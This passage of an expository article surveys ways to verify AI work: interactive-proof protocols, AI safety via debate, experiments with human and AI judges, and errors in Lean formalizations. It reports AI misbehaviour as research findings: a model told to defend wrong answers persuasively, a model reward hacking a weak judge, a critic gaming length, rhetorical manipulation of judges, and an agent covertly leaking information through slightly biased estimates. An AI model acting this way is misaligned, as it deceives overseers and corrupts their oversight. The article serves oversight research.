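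The PCP theorem shows that formal proofs can be rewritten with redundancy that spreads each flaw over a large part of the text. If someone could rewrite the contract this way, a handful of random checks would expose a single bad clause.

The rewriting works because the rule for a correct proof is a formula. The new text contains numerical combinations of pieces of the old one, and the verifier can check whether they fit together as the formula requires. Nobody has a formula for "the lawyer would approve", and she can't evaluate clause 12 plus 57 times clause 700. If a record of her answers were rewritten this way, a few random checks would show that it contains 1,000 approvals, but not that she gave them. Chiesa and colleagues also point to a 2020 result on the limits of PCPs in settings with oracles.

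### The protocol for robust computations

A verifier that already has the list of clauses and a robust standard need only draw clauses at random and ask the lawyer about them. The protocols of Chen and colleagues become useful when a long calculation determines which questions to ask. For example, a program might ask the lawyer which clauses create obligations, work out which obligations could conflict, ask her about those, and combine thousands of answers into a verdict. The program takes too much computation for the verifier to run, and without running it, the verifier can't tell which questions to sample. The simplest version of the protocol deals with this in four steps.

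1. The AI runs the whole program and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record, made with a cryptographic hash function. Later it can reveal any line and prove that the line was there from the start, but it can't change a line without breaking the hash function.
3. It proves, using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that the program would ask exactly these questions and reach the verdict "correct" if it received these answers. This is an exact statement about a fixed record, so the theorems on formal tasks apply.
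4. The verifier picks 2/ε lines at random, has the AI reveal them, and puts those questions to the lawyer. If she disagrees with any of the answers, the verifier rejects.

With ε = 5 percent, the lawyer answers 40 questions. If more than 5 percent of the recorded answers are false, the chance that the lawyer checks none of the false ones is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. If fewer are false, robustness guarantees that the verdict is still right. With 60 questions, that chance falls below 5 percent.

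This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. The other versions differ in what they protect against and how many questions they require.

| Type of computation | Secure against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | Proportional to σ/ε |
| ε-robust, questions in d batches that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | Roughly proportional to σd/ε |
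| ε-robust, any order of questions | Provers with feasible computing power | 2/ε |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Provers with feasible computing power | 1 |

Here σ limits the chance of error to 2^−σ. Using batches adds work because a false answer in an early batch changes which questions the program should send later. Without a hash function, the verifier has to trace the questions back one batch at a time, with a separate proof for each.

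All these versions assume that the honest AI has the lawyer's answers. If it has to ask her for them, she still makes every judgment, and the protocol saves work only for the verifier. To save the lawyer's time, the AI has to predict her answers very accurately. An AI that gets 1 percent of them wrong would fail a 40-question check about a third of the time, even on a sound contract. The verifier could allow a few mistakes, as in the cola test, but would then have to ask more questions.

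The verifier also needs an exact description of the program. Chen and colleagues leave tasks without such a description as an open problem, and also ask which realistic tasks are robust. In our example, the description was "the lawyer approves each clause", which ignores conflicts between clauses. There are 499,500 pairs of clauses, and if one conflicting pair can ruin the deal, sampling pairs is even less promising than sampling clauses.

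### An oracle that is a formula

In the last row of the table, one question replaces any number of questions. This works only if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of fairly low degree, and a small example shows why that matters.

Suppose the oracle answers a question z with 2z + 1 modulo 101, and the program asks about 4, 7 and 12. The right answers are 9, 15 and 25. The AI commits to two polynomials, G(t) = t² + 3, which gives the questions at t = 1, 2 and 3, and F(t) = 2t² + 7, which gives the answers. The verifier draws a random number, say 10. G(10) is 103, or 2 modulo 101, and F(10) is 207, or 5. The verifier asks the oracle about 2 and gets 5, which matches F(10), so it accepts.

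To claim 16 as the second answer, the AI must commit to a polynomial that gives 9, 16 and 25, such as t² + 4t + 4. At t = 10 this equals 144, or 43 modulo 101, and the verifier detects the false claim. The false polynomial agrees with the true one at only two of the 101 possible draws.

The verifier's one question was about 2, a value the program had never asked about. A formula can be evaluated at 2, but a lawyer might not be able to answer a question about it, and sum-check failed for the same reason. Chen and colleagues suggest using the protocol with databases instead, since anyone can extend a table of zeros and ones to a polynomial. But each value of the extension generally depends on the whole database, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step toward handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.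 A lawyer whose judgments such a model could imitate closely might eventually qualify, though nobody has shown that any lawyer does.

### Getting the lawyer to sign

Chiesa and colleagues get around the impossibility theorem differently, by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The lawyer signs each judgment together with the question. The AI then proves that it holds a complete set of signed answers that lead to the verdict "correct". The verifier never has to consult her, and the method works even if one bad clause makes the whole contract incorrect, because the AI can't forge her approval of that clause.

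She still has to judge all 1,000 clauses once, so this doesn't help developers who want to save her time. It would help fifty banks that were lending under the same contract and each wanted proof that she had approved it. The banks would have to trust her to sign only her genuine judgments and to protect her key.

The signed version can also keep the contract secret from the people checking it. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures, no protocol can do this for every computation that uses a random oracle, even if the verifier can run for at least as long as the original computation. In the table of molecules, for example, the verifier has to learn the molecule before it can test it.

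### When the person checking makes mistakes

In these models the lawyer's judgment is correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats the human as a verifier who may misread things or lose concentration.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Before talking to the AI, the organizer writes down every requirement, for example that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer draws the requirement about Lee, the check fails no matter how the AI explains the overlap.

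She keeps a score that starts at 1 and accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a bad schedule. With δ = 5 percent, she needs a score of 20. Let q be the highest chance that a bad schedule passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that she performs a check correctly. She divides the score by 1 − c(1 − q) after each pass and ends the review after a single failure. A bad schedule reaches a score of 20 with probability at most 5 percent, whatever the AI says and however it adapts. By the same reasoning, a charlatan forecaster is unlikely ever to get far ahead of an informed rival.

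Suppose there are ten requirements and the schedule violates one. Each random check finds the violation with probability 1/10, so q is 0.9. If the organizer never makes mistakes, she needs 29 passed checks to bring the chance of missing the violation below 5 percent, since 0.9²⁸ is still above it. She could instead check all ten requirements once and be certain, with about a third of the work.

Part of the waste comes from drawing the same requirement more than once. If she never erred, she could cross off each requirement after checking it and finish after ten. But she might misread the entries for Lee's sessions, so she can't safely cross off that requirement, and independent draws give her another chance to notice the overlap. Mistakes can also make her reject a good schedule. By the second theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the probability that she accepts a good schedule is at least the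 probability that, in every round, the AI answers adequately and she checks the answer correctly. The table assumes that the AI always answers adequately.

| Chance that she performs a check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

The last column is a lower limit because it assumes that any mistake could lead her to reject a good schedule. She can do much better by looking again whenever a check seems to fail, and rejecting the schedule only if the check seems to fail both times. If each look is right 90 percent of the time and the two looks are independent, she needs 36 passed checks and accepts a good schedule about 70 percent of the time.

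This rule is impractical for longer lists. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and 90 percent accuracy, the organizer would need more than 300 passed checks, but they allow her only 20 rounds. She can use some checks to follow up anything that looks suspicious, as long as she sets aside a fixed share for random draws, but only the random draws count toward the guarantee. With ten requirements and random draws in half the rounds, an organizer who makes no mistakes would need 59 rounds, compared with 29 if every round were a random draw.

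Random checks work much better when each one tests the whole claim. Rūsiņš Freivalds's test checks whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If even one entry of C is wrong, the comparison fails at least half the time, whatever the size of the tables. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, one test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute C by the standard method, and five tests miss an error at most about 3 percent of the time. The conference schedule has no algebraic structure that would make a single error show up in half of the possible tests.

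Zhang and colleagues use this test to show that several small checks can be better than one big one. A person who multiplies the tables directly may get tired and make a mistake, while five short tests leave less room for error. In their example, the targets are to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones. The five tests meet both targets, while the single exact check narrowly misses the first, accepting 6.2 percent of false claims. But they assumed the figures for mental effort, and the single check meets both targets if they halve its assumed difficulty.

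### Simulations with a language model as checker

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defends its answer to a multiple-choice question and another, usually weaker, model challenges it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. In the table, an answer counts as accepted if the checker approved it and the defender never changed it.

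| Questions | Defender and checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

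On GPQA Diamond, the first two checkers accepted few wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A client who questions an adviser about an unfamiliar area of law could easily do the same.

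They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and should stay convincing. These rates are fairly low, but the simulations tried only two ways of lying, whereas the theorems cover all of them. The simulations also don't test the theorems, because the checker chose its own questions, kept no score and could accept without asking anything.

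No people took part, so the accuracy of human reviewers, which the theorems depend on, is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues cite some discouraging evidence from experiments that Saunders and others ran in 2020. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, much as a lawyer might see only one clause of a contract. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

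## Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides

A verifier that can question only one AI may need 950 human judgments to find a single bad clause in a 1,000-clause contract. If a second AI is arguing for rejection and knows which clause is bad, it can point to that clause, and a lawyer then has to read only that one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debates of this kind in *AI safety via debate*.

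In the debate game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The developers train the agents on the verdicts. After training, an agent can answer without a debate.

Suppose a judge asks two AI advisers where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument, in which each adviser makes its strongest reply, rather than a full comparison of the two places. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a professional's move in the board game Go can still count the score at the end and infer who played better.

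The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. They ran a small test in which a simple classifier judged images of handwritten digits, seeing only the pixels that two agents chose to reveal. With six pixels, the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents could pick misleading pixels but couldn't forge them. Debate needs this kind of evidence, and Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin is never revealed. Debating whether a new café will draw 250 customers a day has a similar problem, because nobody can observe the answer when the owner signs the lease.

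### Why debate works with an oracle

To compare debate with interactive proofs, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast procedure. With no agents, the procedure can answer questions in P. With one agent supplying evidence, it can settle questions in NP. With two agents, the answer is "yes" if the first can make a statement that the judge accepts whatever the second replies. With polynomially many turns, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

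Unlike the single-prover proofs for PSPACE, debate still works when the judge has to consult an oracle. The judge applies its procedure once, to statements the agents made, and the procedure may include asking a person a question. The proof doesn't depend on how the person reaches an answer, so it holds relative to any oracle, provided that the questions are short enough for the judge to read.

This makes debate more likely than the sum-check protocol to apply to informal tasks, but the theory still treats the judge as a fixed procedure, and tone or fatigue may affect a person's judgment. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the analogy that, in theory, the judge's ability need not limit what people can train a system to do.

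### Halving a disputed calculation

The example of a long calculation shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose a company's stock ledger has 1,024 entries, and for each delivery a clerk has to judge how many units are fit to sell. Alice claims that the final stock is 6,130 units. Bob says it is 6,110, because she counted 20 damaged units in entry 700 as fit to sell. In each round, Alice states the stock at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If Bob accepts her figure, the dispute narrows to the second half of the stretch, and if he rejects it, to the first half.

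| Round | Alice states the stock after entry | Bob's reply | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Right | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Wrong | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Right | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Wrong | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Right | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Right | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Right | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Wrong | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Right | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Right | 700 |

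Alice and Bob now agree that the stock was 4,180 after entry 699. Alice says entry 700 raised it to 4,240, and Bob says 4,220. The clerk inspects one delivery of 60 units and decides whether the 20 damaged ones count. Finding the disputed entry in a ledger with a million entries would take 20 rounds.

Lying elsewhere doesn't help Alice, because the disputed stretch always begins with a right figure and ends with a wrong one, so some entry in it must turn a right figure into a wrong one. If she had told the truth throughout, every stretch Bob could choose would begin and end with right figures, and the clerk would side with her about the last entry left in dispute.

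Much informal work is harder to summarize than this ledger, where one number captures everything that matters about the first 512 entries. To follow the second half of a scientific argument, a reader may need most of the first half. The clerk can also judge entry 700 alone in this example, but if the company accepted similar damage at entry 50, she might want to treat the two alike, and she won't know about entry 50 unless a debater mentions it. Her decision is also correct by definition in the model, but if she accepts the damaged units and customers return them all, the debate has ended with the wrong total.

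### What the debaters have to compute

Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. A problem in PSPACE can require exponentially many steps, and if an honest Bob can't work out the state at the midpoint, he doesn't know which half to dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power.

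In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, Bob would name entry 700. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only a little faster than the calculation itself, and the number of human judgments stays constant. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other, which can't coordinate their answers.

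Debate covers work that a person could check by reading the whole argument, given enough time. The debaters, like the single AI defending a contract, need to predict human judgments accurately. Chen and colleagues point out that debate also assumes that the two AI models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. If both models have a blind spot that covers clause 417, neither will mention the clause.

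Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgments that vary from person to person. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and claims that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

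Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong result, so the theorem requires that the result not depend too sharply on them. If the probability of every judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K points, and proportionally for larger and smaller shifts. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

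A contract that fails if any clause fails has a large K. If lawyers approved each of 1,000 clauses with certainty, the contract would always pass. If they approved each with probability 99.9 percent, it would pass only 37 percent of the time. A drop of 0.1 percentage points per clause therefore lowers the contract's chance of passing by 63 points, which makes K more than 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions, but if lawyers' judgments vary, the theorem doesn't reduce the checking needed for documents like these. Panels could help if lawyers almost always agree, because taking the majority vote of 101 lawyers on each clause brings K below 3. Repetition didn't protect a verifier who faced a single lying AI, but here a rival AI can point to the clause where the claimed panel answer is false.

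The constant can also be large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol draws about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce that number, but nobody could use the protocol as written with human judges.

### Errors that nobody can locate

So far, Bob has been able to name the wrong step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people played the debaters and judges, arguing mostly about physics. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made them state explicit claims. Some used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team designed a rule that let an opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute. But the team found no remedy for one tactic, which it called an obfuscated argument.

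The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. If the debater makes ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 1,000. Both debaters can be confident that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range. In the ledger example, by contrast, he could work out the stock after entry 512 himself.

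The judge can't simply reject every argument in which Bob suspects an error he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Checking a step will rarely help her tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the bad one is right too. She also has to make very fine distinctions. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100 and 96 percent, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure to favor the honest side.

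They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small or robust enough that random checking would find a fatal flaw, and that many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments. For example, an engineer who has seen hundreds of designs may rightly be 90 percent sure that a new one will fail, yet be unable to write out her reasons in steps that a layperson could check.

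### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The paper corrects their 2025 preprint, whose main theorem was wrong because of how it defined the stability condition described below.

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few sub-claims.
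2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim, and Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old ones in the direction she predicted.
5. At the last level a person judges what remains, and Alice gains or loses in proportion to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer.

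Suppose Alice's claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can express this by giving each sub-claim a 90 percent chance and the whole claim no chance. Alice then has to show that he is wrong about a particular sub-claim. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his 90 percent is only 10 points too low. If she hides the error again one level down, he is off by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing.

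In general, Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using moderately more computing power than she has. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test for a similar reason, but here the method helps the honest side. The computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q sub-claims, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The theory therefore suits arguments that split into only a few sub-claims at a time.

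Bob could abuse this freedom by giving slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims of a sound argument. The protocol therefore guarantees Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, even if the errors tend to occur together. A lower ρ is better.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ |
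|---|---|
| Both halves of a chain are right | 2 |
| A majority of 300 studies, when 200 support it | 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies, when 50 support it | 50 |
| All 1,000 clauses are good | 1,000 |

If 200 of 300 studies are in favor, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those 200, or 50 studies, to remove the majority. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, the conclusion is wrong at most 4 percent of the time. If only 50 of 99 studies are in favor, one unsound study among those 50 is enough to remove the majority.

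A chain of 1,024 steps is harder than it looks because it must be split ten times. With ρ = 2 at each split, the factors multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if nobody knows where the error is, the theory offers no improvement over checking every step. The protocol gives up some completeness to stay sound, because an honest Bob can defeat any false argument, stable or not, but can also defeat a true one that is too unstable.

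The reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average gain of at least 1/4,096, while the last round alone can change the payoff by as much as 1. Developers would have to train her using that small average gain.

### What the newer theorems add

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified Bob's job further. After Alice breaks up her claim, Bob either shows that the claim depends too sharply on individual sub-claims, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random to pursue. If she falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must be wrong or misdescribed, so one random pick catches her at least that often.

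Suppose the argument has five levels, each with 99 sub-claims and ρ = 4. A single run then has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie, and about 3,000 runs raise that chance to 95 percent. Searching the whole argument would mean examining 99⁵ sub-claims, about 9.5 billion. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

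Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgments as a black box, so a much better one would have to use some regularity in how people judge. They think it is reasonable to distrust any argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence and on fuzzy judgments. But engineers do approve machines in which all 200 parts have to hold. They check every part, and this protocol would not save them that work.

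#### Counting what the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. For a calculation of about a million simple logical operations, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob either accepts them all or disputes one. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the disputed operation and three more for its two inputs and output.

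If the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits, the problems that debate can settle are essentially those in PSPACE. The judge has to read about that many bits to settle any question whose answer depends on all n bits.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it measures the judge's work in bits rather than hours. Whether a study has a serious flaw is a single bit, but an expert may need a week to determine it. The theorem shows that a judge needs few such answers, so debate saves the most time when each answer is quick to find.

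#### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debate may change a client's beliefs about more than the question being debated. Even debaters who make only true claims can choose which to present, in what order and with what emphasis. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how an agent could use that freedom to pursue its own goal while still winning. For example, two advisers might correctly settle whether a board should buy a certain company, while one of them chooses examples that make the board distrust a different supplier.

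Holland and colleagues work this out for the protocol in which Alice estimates how people would judge. Because the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, Alice can shift each estimate slightly to convey information about something outside the question. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which limits how much Alice can convey this way but gives the judge more work.

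#### Learning what the judge accepts

The theorems also show that a winning strategy exists, but not that a system in training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn from the judge's verdicts which arguments she accepts. In some of its examples, debaters who compete can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent who only wants to win may avoid arguments that would teach both sides something.

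The judge's errors do more damage here than in ordinary learning, where a few wrong labels add roughly that many mistakes, plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues construct debates in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k if she misjudges k rounds. With d = 10 and five misjudged rounds, that could mean about 50 mistakes.

They also doubt that computing power will set advanced AI apart from people. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, so a system that seems to do so has probably learned regularities in the cases that arise in practice, as an experienced investor or physician does. If they are right, the important question for informal tasks is whether training can teach a system what a good judge would conclude, which a theorem about PSPACE doesn't settle.

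### Experiments with people

Researchers need an answer key to score judges, so the main experiments use questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Two copies of a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated in three turns of at most 100 words each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. In a comparison condition, one copy argued for a single assigned answer. The judges chose a statement before and after seeing the arguments.

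| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate and combined their answers in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate probably helped, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. The judges who read debates began below 50 percent, where even random changes of mind would tend to raise their score. With about 100 people in each experiment, the margin of error on 57.6 percent is roughly 10 points either way, so the range includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support this.

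Debaters can also sway judges in ways unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories with known culprits, with one AI accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. Among 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four techniques had effects in the same direction, but none was statistically significant alone.

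Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. However, training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways judges, over far more attempts.

### Experiments with AI judges

Researchers often use weaker AI models as judges in place of people because the models are cheap and fast. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall was not quite significant. Panels of AI judges gave no significant improvement.

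*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Compared with hearing only the solver, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. When the critic didn't help, the judge tended to treat an objection as an opinion to summarize. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

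In theory, debate gets its power from many rounds of replies. Here, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. These judges saw the whole problem and solution, and the critic could often point straight to a failing test case, much as Bob can name entry 700 directly instead of finding it through ten halvings.

The effect of training may be more important. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one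 and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers. The higher accuracy also lasted through much more training. That is valuable on tasks with no answer key, where developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

In early runs, the critic learned to write ever longer objections and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. But the limit can keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to follow.

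## Mathematical problems translated into a proof assistant

The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted. Mathematicians can rule this out by writing a proof in a formal language that lets a program check every step, since jargon and confidence don't affect the program. They also agree on what counts as a good argument far more than investors or lawyers do. So if any informal activity is easy to formalize, it should be mathematics. But someone still has to translate the question, and the program can't check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant.

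### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier results and a few standard axioms. Someone who has a theorem's statement but no proof can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean flags the theorem as unproved. A shared library called Mathlib supplies standard definitions and many known theorems.

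In the vocabulary of interactive proofs, the proof is a certificate, its author is the untrusted prover and the kernel is the verifier. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author or even follow the argument. Completeness, the guarantee that every true statement has a proof the verifier accepts, is weaker. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that a correct argument may rely on well-known results that Mathlib lacks, which its author must first rebuild in Lean. Some statements may also be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

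The kernel checks the proof against the statement exactly as someone typed it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. The expression 1/2 × 2 equals 1 when calculated with fractions. But if Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), division drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and the answer is 0. The kernel will accept a proof of either answer, depending on which kind of number the statement uses.

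### Errors in a library of open problems

*Formal Conjectures* describes Google DeepMind's public library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small tests of definitions. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalizations, which the maintainers sort into three levels by where the error lay.

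| Level | Type of error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: the original was accurate and explicit | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changed how Lean grouped a formula |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | A definition overlooked how Lean represents polynomials |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | A translator left out a condition, and the claim became provably false |
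| Underspecified: the original was accurate but left something unsaid | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | An author meant "for large N" without writing it |
| Source: the original was not what its author intended | Reporting | 15 (5%) | "At most" dropped out when Erdős restated a problem |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős Problem #728 |

The polynomial error is typical of the second row. Lean treats 3x + 1 as having a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power. A contributor defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd, and since 0 is even, no polynomial qualified. The example with the unstated "for large N" comes from a list of problems by the mathematician Ben Green. One asks whether two fairly large sets of whole numbers between 1 and N must contain a pair, one from each set, whose sum is composite (not prime). For N = 1 both sets can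 only be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. Any reader of Green's list would know that he didn't mean N = 1.

About 87 percent of the fixed errors were translation errors, which a Lean expert can often correct without knowing the field. The remaining 13 percent came from the original text. These errors are harder to correct, and probably harder to notice because a reviewer who compares the Lean version with the text will find that the two match. The true share of source errors may therefore be higher than 13 percent.

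The 291 fixes are also a poor guide to how many errors remain. The maintainers later audited a random sample of 100 statements from an early release, none of them open problems, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

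Automated provers help find such errors. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove and disprove everything in the library, and when people inspect the successes, they mostly find misformalizations. If a system quickly disproves a conjecture that has resisted experts for decades, the formal statement usually doesn't match the original problem. The system has exploited the mismatch, and its proof can be checked by anyone.

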